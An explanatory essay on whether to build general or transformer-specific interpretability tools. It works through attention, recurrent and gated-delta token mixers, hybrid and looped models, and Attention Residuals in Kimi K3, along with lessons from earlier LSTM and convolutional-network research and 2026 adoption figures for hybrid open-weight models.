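# General or transformer-specific interpretability tools: which to build when model architectures may change

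## The choice and the models it concerns

Interpretability research studies which of a neural network's internal numbers carry which information, and how the network gets from its input to its output. Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most interpretability research on them has dealt with a single design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Some of the resulting tools need only what nearly every network has, such as weights or the vectors it computes between input and output. Others need parts specific to the transformer, especially the attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

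Researchers must decide whether to build general or transformer-specific interpretability tools, knowing that model architectures may change. Work on one kind takes time away from the other, and tools take a long time to mature. The transformer paper dates from June 2017, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out a general way to reverse-engineer such models four and a half years later. It studied only toy versions with at most two layers and some of the usual parts removed. A similar project on image networks already existed, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that details of the transformer required a rather different approach. This single case is weak evidence of how long the next tool will take, but a tool begun now may mature only when the models in use are several generations newer. A tool fitted to attention can use everything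 researchers have learned about it if those models still rely on attention. Otherwise some of that work is lost, and how much depends on which parts of the model change.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so at any depth the vector at a given position is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Write hₜ for the stream at position t, and leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. One layer then makes two additions:

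h′ₜ = hₜ + Σ head(h₁, …, hₜ), summed over the layer's attention heads

h″ₜ = h′ₜ + MLP(h′ₜ)

Attention supplies the first addition. Each head has learned matrices Q, K and V, which it multiplies with the stream to get three shorter vectors per token: a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It scores each token up to the current one by the dot product of the current query with that token's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

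wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d), with i and j running from 1 to t

Here d is the length of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because the dot product of two random vectors grows with their length, and they suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The head's output is the weighted mix of values, sent back to the stream through a fourth matrix O:

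head output at t = O Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ

In the original model each layer had eight such heads, with keys of 64 numbers and a stream of 512.

The weights wₜᵢ for a whole text form a table called the attention pattern, with one row per token. Researchers liked it from the start. Vaswani and colleagues printed examples and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues later pointed out that the formulas separate into two parts that researchers can study independently. Q and K determine which tokens a head takes information from, while V and O determine what it takes and how that enters the stream.

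The MLP (multilayer perceptron) supplies the second addition. In the original design it is

MLP(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and the layer applies it to each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It moves nothing between positions. Only attention does that, which makes attention the transformer's token mixer: the part of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another.

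A residual stream does not require a particular token mixer. Layers of Mamba, a recurrent architecture with no attention heads, add their outputs to a residual stream just as transformer layers do, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. A tool that needs only the residual stream can therefore be applied to both architectures.

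### Recurrent token mixers

A model that uses attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Attention also compares all pairs of tokens, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the length. A recurrent token mixer instead keeps a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, and updates it at each token.

The two mechanisms are closer than they look. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, start from the attention formula and drop the softmax. What remains can be regrouped:

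Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) qₜ

The bracket on the right no longer contains the query. It is a matrix with a fixed number of entries, and a layer can build it up token by token and then discard the keys and values. Call it S. Most later designs also let old content fade, which gives

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, with output Sₜ qₜ

where αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. This is, up to details, the update in Mamba-2, the successor of Mamba. Each write stores a value under a key, and multiplying the state by a key recovers the value, more or less.

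A small example shows why the answer is only "more or less" right. Three tokens have keys of length one: k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0, 1) and k₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Their values are 10, 20 and 30, and α is 1, so nothing fades. After two tokens the state is (10, 20). A query equal to k₁ returns exactly 10 and a query equal to k₂ returns exactly 20, because the two keys are perpendicular. The third token adds 30 × (0.6, 0.8) = (18, 24), and the state becomes (28, 44). The query k₁ now returns 28 instead of 10, because the third key partly overlaps the first and adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the answer.

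Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, give the general form of this leak for keys of length one and no fading:

S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over all other tokens i

In the example, the extra term is 0.6 × 30 = 18. It is zero only when every other contributing key is perpendicular to kⱼ or the leaks happen to cancel. Schlag and colleagues note that a space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular keys. Texts run to many thousands of tokens, so some interference is certain.

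Fading helps a little, at the price of weakening everything in the state equally. The delta rule is more selective. Before writing, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for the new key, and it writes only the difference between that and the new value. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two ideas in the gated delta rule, which current hybrids use in this or a closely related form:

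Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. The layer clears its memory when α is near 0, which is useful when the text changes subject, and follows the pure delta rule when α is 1.

The table applies each rule to the example. The fading rows use α = 0.5 at the third token, and the delta rows use β = 1. For comparison, the last row gives ordinary attention over the same three keys, with the dot products multiplied by ten. A trained head can sharpen its scores this way with longer query and key vectors.

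| Rule | Query k₁ (stored: 10) | Query k₂ (stored: 20) | Query k₃ (stored: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 28 | 44 | 52 |
| Addition with fading | 23 | 34 | 41 |
| Delta rule | 14.8 | 26.4 | 30 |
| Gated delta rule | 16.4 | 25.2 | 30 |
| Attention | 10.4 | 21.2 | 28.5 |

The delta rule recovers the newest value exactly but still distorts the older two, though much less. Attention also blends values, but it keeps its three stored pairs separate and intact, so sharper scores would bring each answer arbitrarily close to the stored value.

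Better settings of α and β cannot always repair a recurrent state. Oh and colleagues prove this with a case in which the first of three keys is the sum of the other two, the first value means "no" and the later two mean "yes". The state's output for the first key always equals the sum of its outputs for the other two, so if both of those lean towards "yes", the first does too. Plain addition gets two of the three outputs wrong, and the best possible gated delta rule gets one wrong. They chose the keys to force this result, and a trained model can learn keys that overlap less, so the proof doesn't show how often real models fail this way.

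Yang and colleagues tested the rules on trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, which had to retrieve one item hidden in a long filler text. With about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the delta rule alone retrieved it 98.8% of the time, and Mamba-2, which only fades its state, 30.4%. With about 4,000 tokens of real essays as filler, the delta rule fell to 18.6% while Mamba-2 scored 56.2%, because a state that never fades fills up with plausible but useless material. The gated delta rule, which combines the two controls, scored 91.8% on the first test and 92.2% on the second. These results strongly support having both controls, though the gated delta rule fell to 29.6% with 8,000 tokens of essays.

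A recurrent layer's state is unusual for interpretability because it changes with every token, like an activation, but the layer multiplies queries by it as if it were a weight matrix. Schlag and colleagues call such states "fast weights", which the ordinary, slow weights program as the model processes the text. The state also has no separate entry for each earlier token. In an attention layer, a researcher who wants to know where a piece of information came from can at least look up a row of attention weights. A recurrent layer stores no such row, so the researcher has to reconstruct it from the updates to the state.

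### Hybrid and looped models

A hybrid model combines attention with recurrent token mixers, usually in alternating layers. The recurrent layers process most of the text with little computation, and the attention layers give the model access to individual earlier tokens. In an overview of such designs, Raschka finds the ratio of the two kinds of layer more informative than the label "hybrid". The ratio also matters when choosing interpretability tools, because attention-based tools can analyze much more of a model with one attention layer in four than of a model with one in eight.

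Experiments by Yang and colleagues show a reason to mix attention with recurrence. On six tasks that require finding facts in a passage, their purely recurrent model averaged 30.6% and a comparable transformer 37.0%, while two hybrids reached 39.0% and 40.1%. The hybrids' attention was limited to a window of roughly the latest 2,000 tokens, which was long enough to cover each test input in full. The scores therefore show that some attention restores retrieval within the window, but the tests did not measure retrieval beyond it.

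A looped model runs the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times before it produces a token. If F is the block, the stream goes from h to F(h) to F(F(h)) and so on. Four layers run eight times perform as many steps of computation as an ordinary stack of 32 layers, but with only four layers' worth of weights. This recurrence runs through depth, while the recurrent state runs along the text. The two are independent choices, since the block inside a loop can use attention, a recurrent mixer or both. A tool that assumes each layer runs once may therefore fail on a looped model even if the model keeps every attention head.

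### Where the question comes from

Mamba and similar models prompted researchers to ask whether their tools would work on new architectures. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose asked this in April 2024 in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) had caught up with transformers of equal size, which suggested to them that "future systems may be built on completely new architectures". In July, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso asked how well current techniques would generalise to future models, and reported early evidence that tools for tracing circuits work on a small Mamba model.

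Tlaie asked the broadest version of this question a little later, in the LessWrong post *A short project on Mamba*. Almost all the interpretability work Tlaie had seen people excited about concerned transformers, and a competitive alternative now existed. Tlaie therefore asked whether the field's conceptual foundations were reasonably independent of the model, and whether mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to recover the algorithms inside a network, could survive another paradigm shift like the one transformers brought.

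The project behind the post took about 20 hours of spare time and used a stripped-down Mamba that learned to classify whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by a given prime. Tlaie chose this kind of task because researchers had already analysed small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The model showed grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones, which Tlaie had not been sure would happen outside transformers. A standard statistical decomposition of the model's internal gates produced nothing interpretable. A second one, borrowed from neuroscience, produced components that seemed to follow the course of learning and to differ between odd and even sums. These are correlations in one toy model, which is too little evidence to base a research strategy on.

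The decomposition Tlaie used is general in the sense that it would run on activations from any network. But Tlaie applied it to Mamba's gates, which control how much of the old state survives each update, and chose them because of what was already known about how Mamba works.

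## What it means for a tool to depend on an architecture

Many tools mix general and specific parts, as Tlaie's analysis did, so sorting them into two groups loses information. It is more useful to list what a researcher must give each tool to get an answer. A tool is architecture-specific if that list includes a part of the model that other architectures may lack, and general otherwise.

### What a tool must be given

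The tools that depend least on architecture need only a model's outputs. Researchers can question any language model and record its answers or its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. These tools miss whatever the model computes but does not express. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts that researchers have recovered facts from a model's intermediate layers that it had been instructed not to reveal.

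Many tools need a vector of activations from some site in the network. A linear probe, for example, is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from such a vector. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives the usual form, for a probe that detects hazards:

P(hazard | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector, w and b are parameters learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a probability. The formula doesn't depend on how the network computed h. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about its tool for browsing the internal states of recurrent networks, which "only requires access to some time evolving abstract vector representation". But the networks it examined kept two such vectors per token, and one proved easier to work with. Even with a general tool, a researcher needs some knowledge of the architecture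 to choose which vector to use.

Other tools in this group write vectors as well as reading them. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another run and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation. Both require rerunning the rest of the network. Attribution patching avoids most of the reruns by using gradients to estimate the effect:

effect ≈ (h* − h)·∂m/∂h

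where h* is the replacement and m is the measured output. Any network that learned by gradient descent can supply the gradient.

Weight matrices are just as widespread. Parameter decomposition splits them into components so that the network needs only a few components to process any one input.

An additive residual stream is less universal. Direct logit attribution depends on it. Let u be the vector that turns the final stream into the logit of one particular token, and leave out normalisation. Since the final stream is the sum of the embedding e, the attention outputs aₗ and the MLP outputs mₗ, the logit is also a sum:

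logit = u·e + Σₗ u·aₗ + Σₗ u·mₗ

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each attention term by head and by earlier token. In the attention notation above, the share of token i through one head is wₜᵢ (u·Ovᵢ). Splitting by token requires the attention weights, while splitting by layer requires only the sum, so a single tool can depend on the architecture at two levels.

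| The tool must be given | Main tools | Where this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Behavioural tests, analysis of final logits | Nowhere |
| A vector at some site | Linear probes, steering, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, tuned lens | Nowhere, but the choice of site differs |
| Gradients | Attribution patching, Jacobian lens | Networks with steps that have no gradient |
| Weight matrices | Parameter decomposition | Nowhere, but the role of each matrix differs |
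| An additive residual stream | Logit lens, direct logit attribution by layer | LSTMs, many older image networks, partly Kimi K3 |
| An attention pattern | Attention visualisers, direct logit attribution by token, attribution graphs of 2025 | Recurrent layers |

Researchers can sometimes move a tool up this table. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the stream at an intermediate layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses the lens on a transformer for particle physics, notes that the lens assumes the intermediate vector uses the same coordinates as the final one. This is plausible because the layers add to a shared stream, but it isn't guaranteed. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two lenses that correct for a mismatch. The tuned lens learns a separate linear correction for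 each layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates the correction by averaging gradients over web text. Both are more complicated than the logit lens but assume less about the architecture.

The output step is replaceable too. A reward model scores an answer with a single number instead of predicting a token, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such models, projects the residual stream onto the weights that produce this number. *reward-lens* also lists the tools that five years of work on transformers has converged on: the two lenses, direct logit attribution, two methods for finding circuits, and sparse autoencoders. None of these strictly requires an attention pattern, but the lenses and direct logit attribution, in their usual form, read a residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) likewise says the field has settled on one view of the transformer, centred on the stream. Changing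 the residual stream could therefore disrupt more of the standard tools than replacing attention would.

### What can survive a change

The requirements show whether a tool will run on a new architecture, but not whether earlier work with it keeps its value. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on layer 20 of a transformer and it detects false statements. Four things now exist, and a change of architecture affects them differently:

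- The method is the recipe: collect labelled vectors and fit a linear classifier.
- The trained artefact is this particular w and b.
- The finding is that layer 20 of this model carries a readable trace of whether a statement is true.
- The concept is that networks represent properties as directions among their activations.

If the next model has a wider stream, the artefact won't work on it because w has the wrong length. The method still works. The finding becomes a hypothesis about the new model, and the concept gives a reason to test it.

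A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each vector of activations by combining a few of them. The method is general because it needs only the vectors, but a trained dictionary and the labels people attach to its entries apply to only one site in one model. Both must be redone for a new model, whether it is a transformer or a recurrent network. Retraining is a drawback of sparse autoencoders, but architectural change is mostly not the cause. Counting it as architecture dependence would make transformer-specific tools look better than they are.

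Attribution graphs are harder to classify. They show which features in a model (the properties its dictionary entries seem to stand for) influenced each other and the output on one prompt. That idea doesn't require a transformer. But the versions Anthropic published in 2025 hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt and trace linear effects through the remaining computation. This method is transformer-specific, since a recurrent layer has no stored attention pattern to hold fixed.

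### Attention Residuals

The residual stream itself has started to change. In Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, layers retrieve the outputs of earlier layers selectively instead of summing them uniformly (Kimi, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, had described this design in March. Count each attention or MLP step as a layer, and write v₀ for a token's embedding and vᵢ for the output of layer i. In a standard transformer the input to layer l is a plain sum, hₗ = v₀ + v₁ + … + vₗ₋₁. Attention Residuals replace it with a weighted average:

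hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(qₗ·v̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ·v̂ⱼ)

Here v̂ᵢ is vᵢ rescaled to a standard size, and qₗ is a learned vector for layer l. The weights depend on the text because the layer outputs depend on it. The softmax is the same as in ordinary attention, but it is applied across layers instead of tokens. The motivation is that a plain sum keeps growing with depth, so later layers must produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence.

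Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models. K3 therefore uses a block version, which adds up the layer outputs within each block as before and weights only the block sums against one another. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a block spans 12 of the model's transformer layers. The Kimi Team estimates that a standard model needs 1.25 times the computation to match the block version. A gain of that size gives other developers a reason to copy the design, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) already describes a second model that uses it, with four transformer layers per block.

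A small example shows what happens to direct logit attribution. Three sources push the logit of some token up by 1, 4 and 2. In a plain sum the logit is 7. Removing the middle source lowers it by 4, exactly its direct contribution. Now let the final layer weight the sources by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The logit is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.8, and the middle source contributes 2.0. But if a researcher removes it and rescales the other weights to sum to one, they become 0.4 and 0.6 and the logit is 1.6. The loss is only 1.2, because the other sources take over the weight. (In both cases later layers might also react to the removal, which the example leaves out.)

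*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) derives the general rule for small changes. If the output of source i changes by dvᵢ and its score by dzᵢ, the mixture h changes by

dh = αᵢ dvᵢ + αᵢ (vᵢ − h) dzᵢ

The first term is the direct contribution, scaled by the weight. The second appears because changing an output also changes how much of it later layers select. Direct logit attribution omits the second term.

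The tool can be partly repaired. All layers in a block share the block's weight, so a researcher can multiply each layer's contribution by that weight, and the results still sum to the logit. This correctly describes where the logit on one text came from, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a layer wrote something else, because it treats the weights as constants. The 2025 attribution graphs similarly hold attention patterns fixed, which makes the rest of the computation easier to trace.

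Activation patching has a different problem. In a standard transformer, later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the stream, so vectors that replace the stream at one depth for every token determine all later computation. *MicroLens* relies on this in its viewer, a grid with one readable and editable cell for each layer and token. Under Attention Residuals, replacing the input to one layer changes only what that layer writes, because later layers go back to the stored sources. To get the old effect, a researcher has to replace all of these sources, and K3 has up to nine per token. Patching still works, but "the activation at layer 20" could now mean either the layer's input or the set of stored sources.

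The damage might be modest in practice. In the trained models the Kimi Team examined, layers gave most weight to their immediate predecessor, much as if they still had an ordinary stream, though the embedding kept some weight throughout and a few layers drew on much earlier ones. One of the team's experiments suggests that much of the benefit doesn't need text-dependent weights. In a 16-layer model, full Attention Residuals lowered the prediction loss from 1.766 to 1.737. Learned weights that stay the same for every text lowered it to 1.749, about three fifths of that improvement. Fixed weights would keep the sum linear, so direct logit attribution would need only a set of constants, but K3 uses the text-dependent version.

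Attention Residuals also give researchers new values to read, because the model computes explicit weights between layers. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether these weights show which sources matter. He gave 200 retrieval questions to a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the block version and blocked one group of sources at a time. The MLP layers put 23% of their weight on the embedding, and blocking it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 6.38. They put 60% on the running sum of the current block, but blocking that lowered the log-probability by only 1.25. The most recently completed block received about 9%, and blocking it had no detectable effect. The task was artificial, and the model answered only 54% of the four-choice questions correctly. Even so, this mismatch shows that a large weight doesn't establish importance, so the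 new weights need the same causal checks as any other internal quantity.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* contrasts K3 with DeepSeek V4, which widens the residual path with "manifold-constrained hyper-connections". Such a model carries several parallel streams, and learned matrices mix them at each layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams, and adapted patching to it by treating each stream as a separate site. They then erased two streams at a time and restored one of them. When they erased streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, although the two held fairly similar representations. The model was weak (it answered 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly), so these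 percentages may not hold for better ones. Still, activation patching was straightforward to adapt, because it needed only an extra index for the stream and its definition stayed the same.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Researchers have been through changes of architecture before. Until about 2018, most work on the inner life of language models concerned long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with a memory called the cell state. At each token the network updates it by

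cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, gₜ is new content, and the gates fₜ and iₜ, with entries between 0 and 1, control forgetting and writing. Each entry, or cell, has its own gates and can hold a value over many tokens, which gives single cells a chance to carry a meaning of their own. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei looked for such cells in 2015. As Strobelt and colleagues report, selected cells responded to clear events such as an open parenthesis or the start of a web address. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found the most famous one in 2017: a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the text of product reviews. Its value tracked whether a review was positive, and setting it by hand changed the tone of the text that the network wrote.

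The trained artefacts were lost with the networks. Karpathy and colleagues had also counted how often gates stayed almost fully open or closed, and this analysis was lost too because standard transformers have no such gates. Researchers also largely stopped searching for single meaningful cells in the main memory. Elhage and colleagues explain that this search suits transformers badly because the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so a meaningful direction need not line up with any single entry.

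*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) reported that in several transformers, one direction in the activations captures most of the positive–negative distinction, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. Researchers had to use different methods from those that found the sentiment neuron, but that earlier finding gave them good reason to look for a similar representation in transformers.

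Probing carried over from LSTMs to transformers almost unchanged. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) applied the same probe to ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer. The probe looked for a linear map under which distances between word vectors match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, and found one for each model. Given the table, this is expected of a method that needs only a vector per word.

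Some LSTM-era work that seemed obsolete is relevant again. In *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017), Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues built a recurrent network with no nonlinear step in its update, so that they could split each prediction exactly into contributions from earlier characters. After "annual reve", for example, the contribution of "annual" changed the prediction from "reverse" to "revenue". The network matched an LSTM on a small Wikipedia test (1.58 bits per character against 1.59, where lower is better) but did worse on a larger one (1.36 against 1.1), and researchers moved on to other work. The recurrent layers in today's hybrids are also linear in their state once the gates for a text are known. The same method can therefore split a layer's output by token, although in deeper layers each token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens. These layers also have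 gates, as LSTMs did, which made Tlaie's decomposition possible.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Circuit research began with convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters at every position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described curve detectors, neurons in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They viewed the weights between neurons as small images and traced how edge detectors feed into curve detectors. From these cases they argued that networks consist of meaningful features joined into circuits. They also proposed universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and algorithms.

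That way of reading weights did not carry over to transformers, which have no small spatial filters to look at. Elhage and colleagues kept the concept of a circuit but used a new method, working with products of the Q, K, V and O matrices.

Feature visualisation has had more mixed results. It uses gradients to construct an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Its requirements are general, but it works poorly in language models, mainly because text consists of discrete tokens that a researcher cannot adjust gradually. This obstacle comes from the kind of input rather than the transformer, so image transformers provide a cleaner comparison. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* and obtained useful images after reworking the method to solve some technical problems. The images progressed from abstract patterns in early layers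 to objects in late ones, which broadly matches the finding in convolutional networks.

Superposition has the longest history of use across architectures. Many neurons in image networks respond to several unrelated things, and one proposed explanation was that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks without attention. The idea then motivated sparse autoencoders for transformers, and in 2024 Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, an image network. *The Missing Curve Detectors in InceptionV1* reports additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set and that nobody had found by examining neurons one at a time.

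### How much two cases can show

In both architecture changes, trained artefacts were the first to stop working, followed by methods that relied on a component the new architecture lacked. Researchers recovered earlier findings in altered form or only in outline. Methods that needed only a vector remained usable, and the broadest concepts lasted longest. The scale of dependence predicts most of this, and the one clear exception, feature visualisation in language models, had a cause outside the architecture. This reasonably supports using the scale to rank tools by how likely they are to survive a change of architecture.

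This history is weak evidence for a numerical estimate, such as the share of current work that the next change will make obsolete. Both changes ended at the same architecture, so they can't show what happens when the field leaves it. Some of the same people worked in the field before and after the second change and brought their favourite concepts with them. Abandoned ideas are also harder to remember than surviving ones, which makes survival look more common than it was. Finally, most interpretability researchers moved from images to text during the second change, so the effects of the new architecture are hard to separate from those of the new task.

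The current change is also smaller. An LSTM and a transformer share almost no parts, whereas a hybrid keeps some attention layers and usually a residual stream, so the losses should probably be smaller too. Attention Residuals are the exception, because they modify the additive stream on which the field built its main tools, and nothing similar happened in either earlier case.

The ranking is compatible with investing in specialized tools as well as general ones. Olah and colleagues arrived at the concept of a circuit by studying curve detectors in one convolutional network, using a way of reading weights that worked almost nowhere else, and the concept has outlasted the networks that inspired it.

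## Whether leading models are leaving the standard transformer

In a standard transformer, each token attends to all earlier tokens in every layer. Many of the strongest models with public weights no longer work this way. Some replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, and others let each token attend to only a small subset of the earlier tokens. None of the leading models has dropped attention altogether.

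### Layer counts in published models

The table covers six hybrids whose developers have released the weights. The last column gives attention layers as a share of all token mixers.

| Model | Total parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | 1 trillion | 7 in every 8 | 1 in every 8 | 13% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 120 billion | 40 | 8 | 17% |
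| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 30 billion | 23 | 6 | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 34 | 11 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 397 billion | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 26% |

Raschka gives the layer counts for Qwen3.5, Ling and the Nemotron models, and Kimi gives those for K3. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, gives the count for GLM-5.3-Flash. Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers, 23 of which are mixture-of-experts layers. These select a few MLPs from a large set for each token and move no information between positions.

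The recurrent layers differ too. The Nemotron models use Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, which follows the gated delta rule. Ling 2.5 uses a simpler mechanism called Lightning Attention. K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which is recurrent despite its name. KDA replaces the single fading factor αₜ of the gated delta rule with a separate factor for each coordinate of the key:

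Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) lets a head forget one part of its state quickly and keep another part for a long time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. The resulting model, from November 2026, has three KDA layers for each full-attention layer.

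K3's remaining attention layers also differ somewhat from the original kind. They use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token and derives every head's keys and values from it. MLA still computes attention weights over individual tokens, so researchers can extract an attention pattern. But these layers don't explicitly encode position, and information about word order presumably comes mostly from the recurrent layers around them. An attention-based tool would run on these 24 layers, though the heads might not specialise in the same way as in a standard transformer.

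### How common hybrids are

Tan and colleagues list 59 releases from 14 model families, up to 22 September 2026. They class 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 as hybrids, against 9 of 25 from the two years before. This suggests a rapid shift, but their label also covers models with no recurrent layers. Gemma 4, for example, alternates full attention with sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to the most recent part of the text. The picture changes if one counts only models with recurrent layers:

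| Period | Releases | With recurrent layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 2026, to 22 September | 26 | 9 | 35% |

(The survey dates MiniMax-M2 to May 2026, but its successor M2.5 came out in February, so the table counts M2 under 2025. It leaves out one release whose developer did not disclose the architecture.)

By this count, recurrent hybrids became common in 2025 and their share has not grown since. The numbers are small, and the survey's list is hand-picked and omits some hybrids, including Ling 2.5. Six of the nine hybrids from 2026 are Qwen models. Counting model families instead of releases, hybrids are 3 of 11 in 2025 and 4 of 12 in 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten open releases from January and February 2026, three of them recurrent hybrids. A third is therefore a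 reasonable estimate of the hybrid share of recent open releases, but these lists don't show that the share is still rising.

Hybrid models have become more important, however. Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, was an alternative to Alibaba's main models, which used full attention. Alibaba then adopted the hybrid design in its main line with Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and in July K3 showed that the design works at 2.8 trillion parameters. Tan and colleagues compare eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of 22 September. Five have recurrent layers (three of them from Qwen), and five use sparse or windowed attention without recurrence. Only K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer. They point out that this doesn't show that the newer designs make models better, because the eleven also differ in size and training.

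### Why developers replace attention

Engineers call an attention layer's stored keys and values the key-value cache. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model with 41 layers, each with four sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. Every token therefore adds 2 × 4 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per layer to the cache, or 41,984 in total. At two bytes per number, a text of about a million tokens takes 88 gigabytes, more than the memory of one H800, the 80-gigabyte processor used in the paper's speed tests. The model already reduces the cache through grouped-query attention, in which its 64 query heads share the four sets. Without sharing, the cache would be 16 times larger.

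If three quarters of these layers were recurrent, the cache would shrink to about 22 gigabytes, plus the recurrent states. Each KDA layer in K3 has 96 heads, each with a state of 128 × 128 numbers, or about 1.6 million in total. One layer of the test model caches that many numbers after about 1,500 tokens, but the recurrent state doesn't grow with the text. According to Kimi, KDA makes K3 generate text up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens.

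Agents have made these savings more valuable. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, explains that long inputs used to be mainly books or reports that a user submitted once. An agent accumulates search results, code, tool outputs and error messages over dozens of steps and can't safely discard the earlier ones, so each step has to process a longer history than the last.

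Recurrence also makes it harder to reuse computation between requests. Successive requests from an agent mostly begin with the same text, so providers save the key-value cache for that text and reuse it. If a new request shares only the first half of an old one, they can cut the cache at that point. They can't cut a recurrent state, because it mixes all tokens together, so they need to have saved a copy from the point where the shared text ends. Kimi charges a tenth as much for input already in the cache ($0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00), and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work hits the cache. The company had to write new caching code for KDA.

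The more serious drawback is weak exact recall, which Yang and colleagues found in their tests even with the gated delta rule. The remaining attention layers are meant to compensate, but Raschka notes that they don't undo the compression in the recurrent layers between them.

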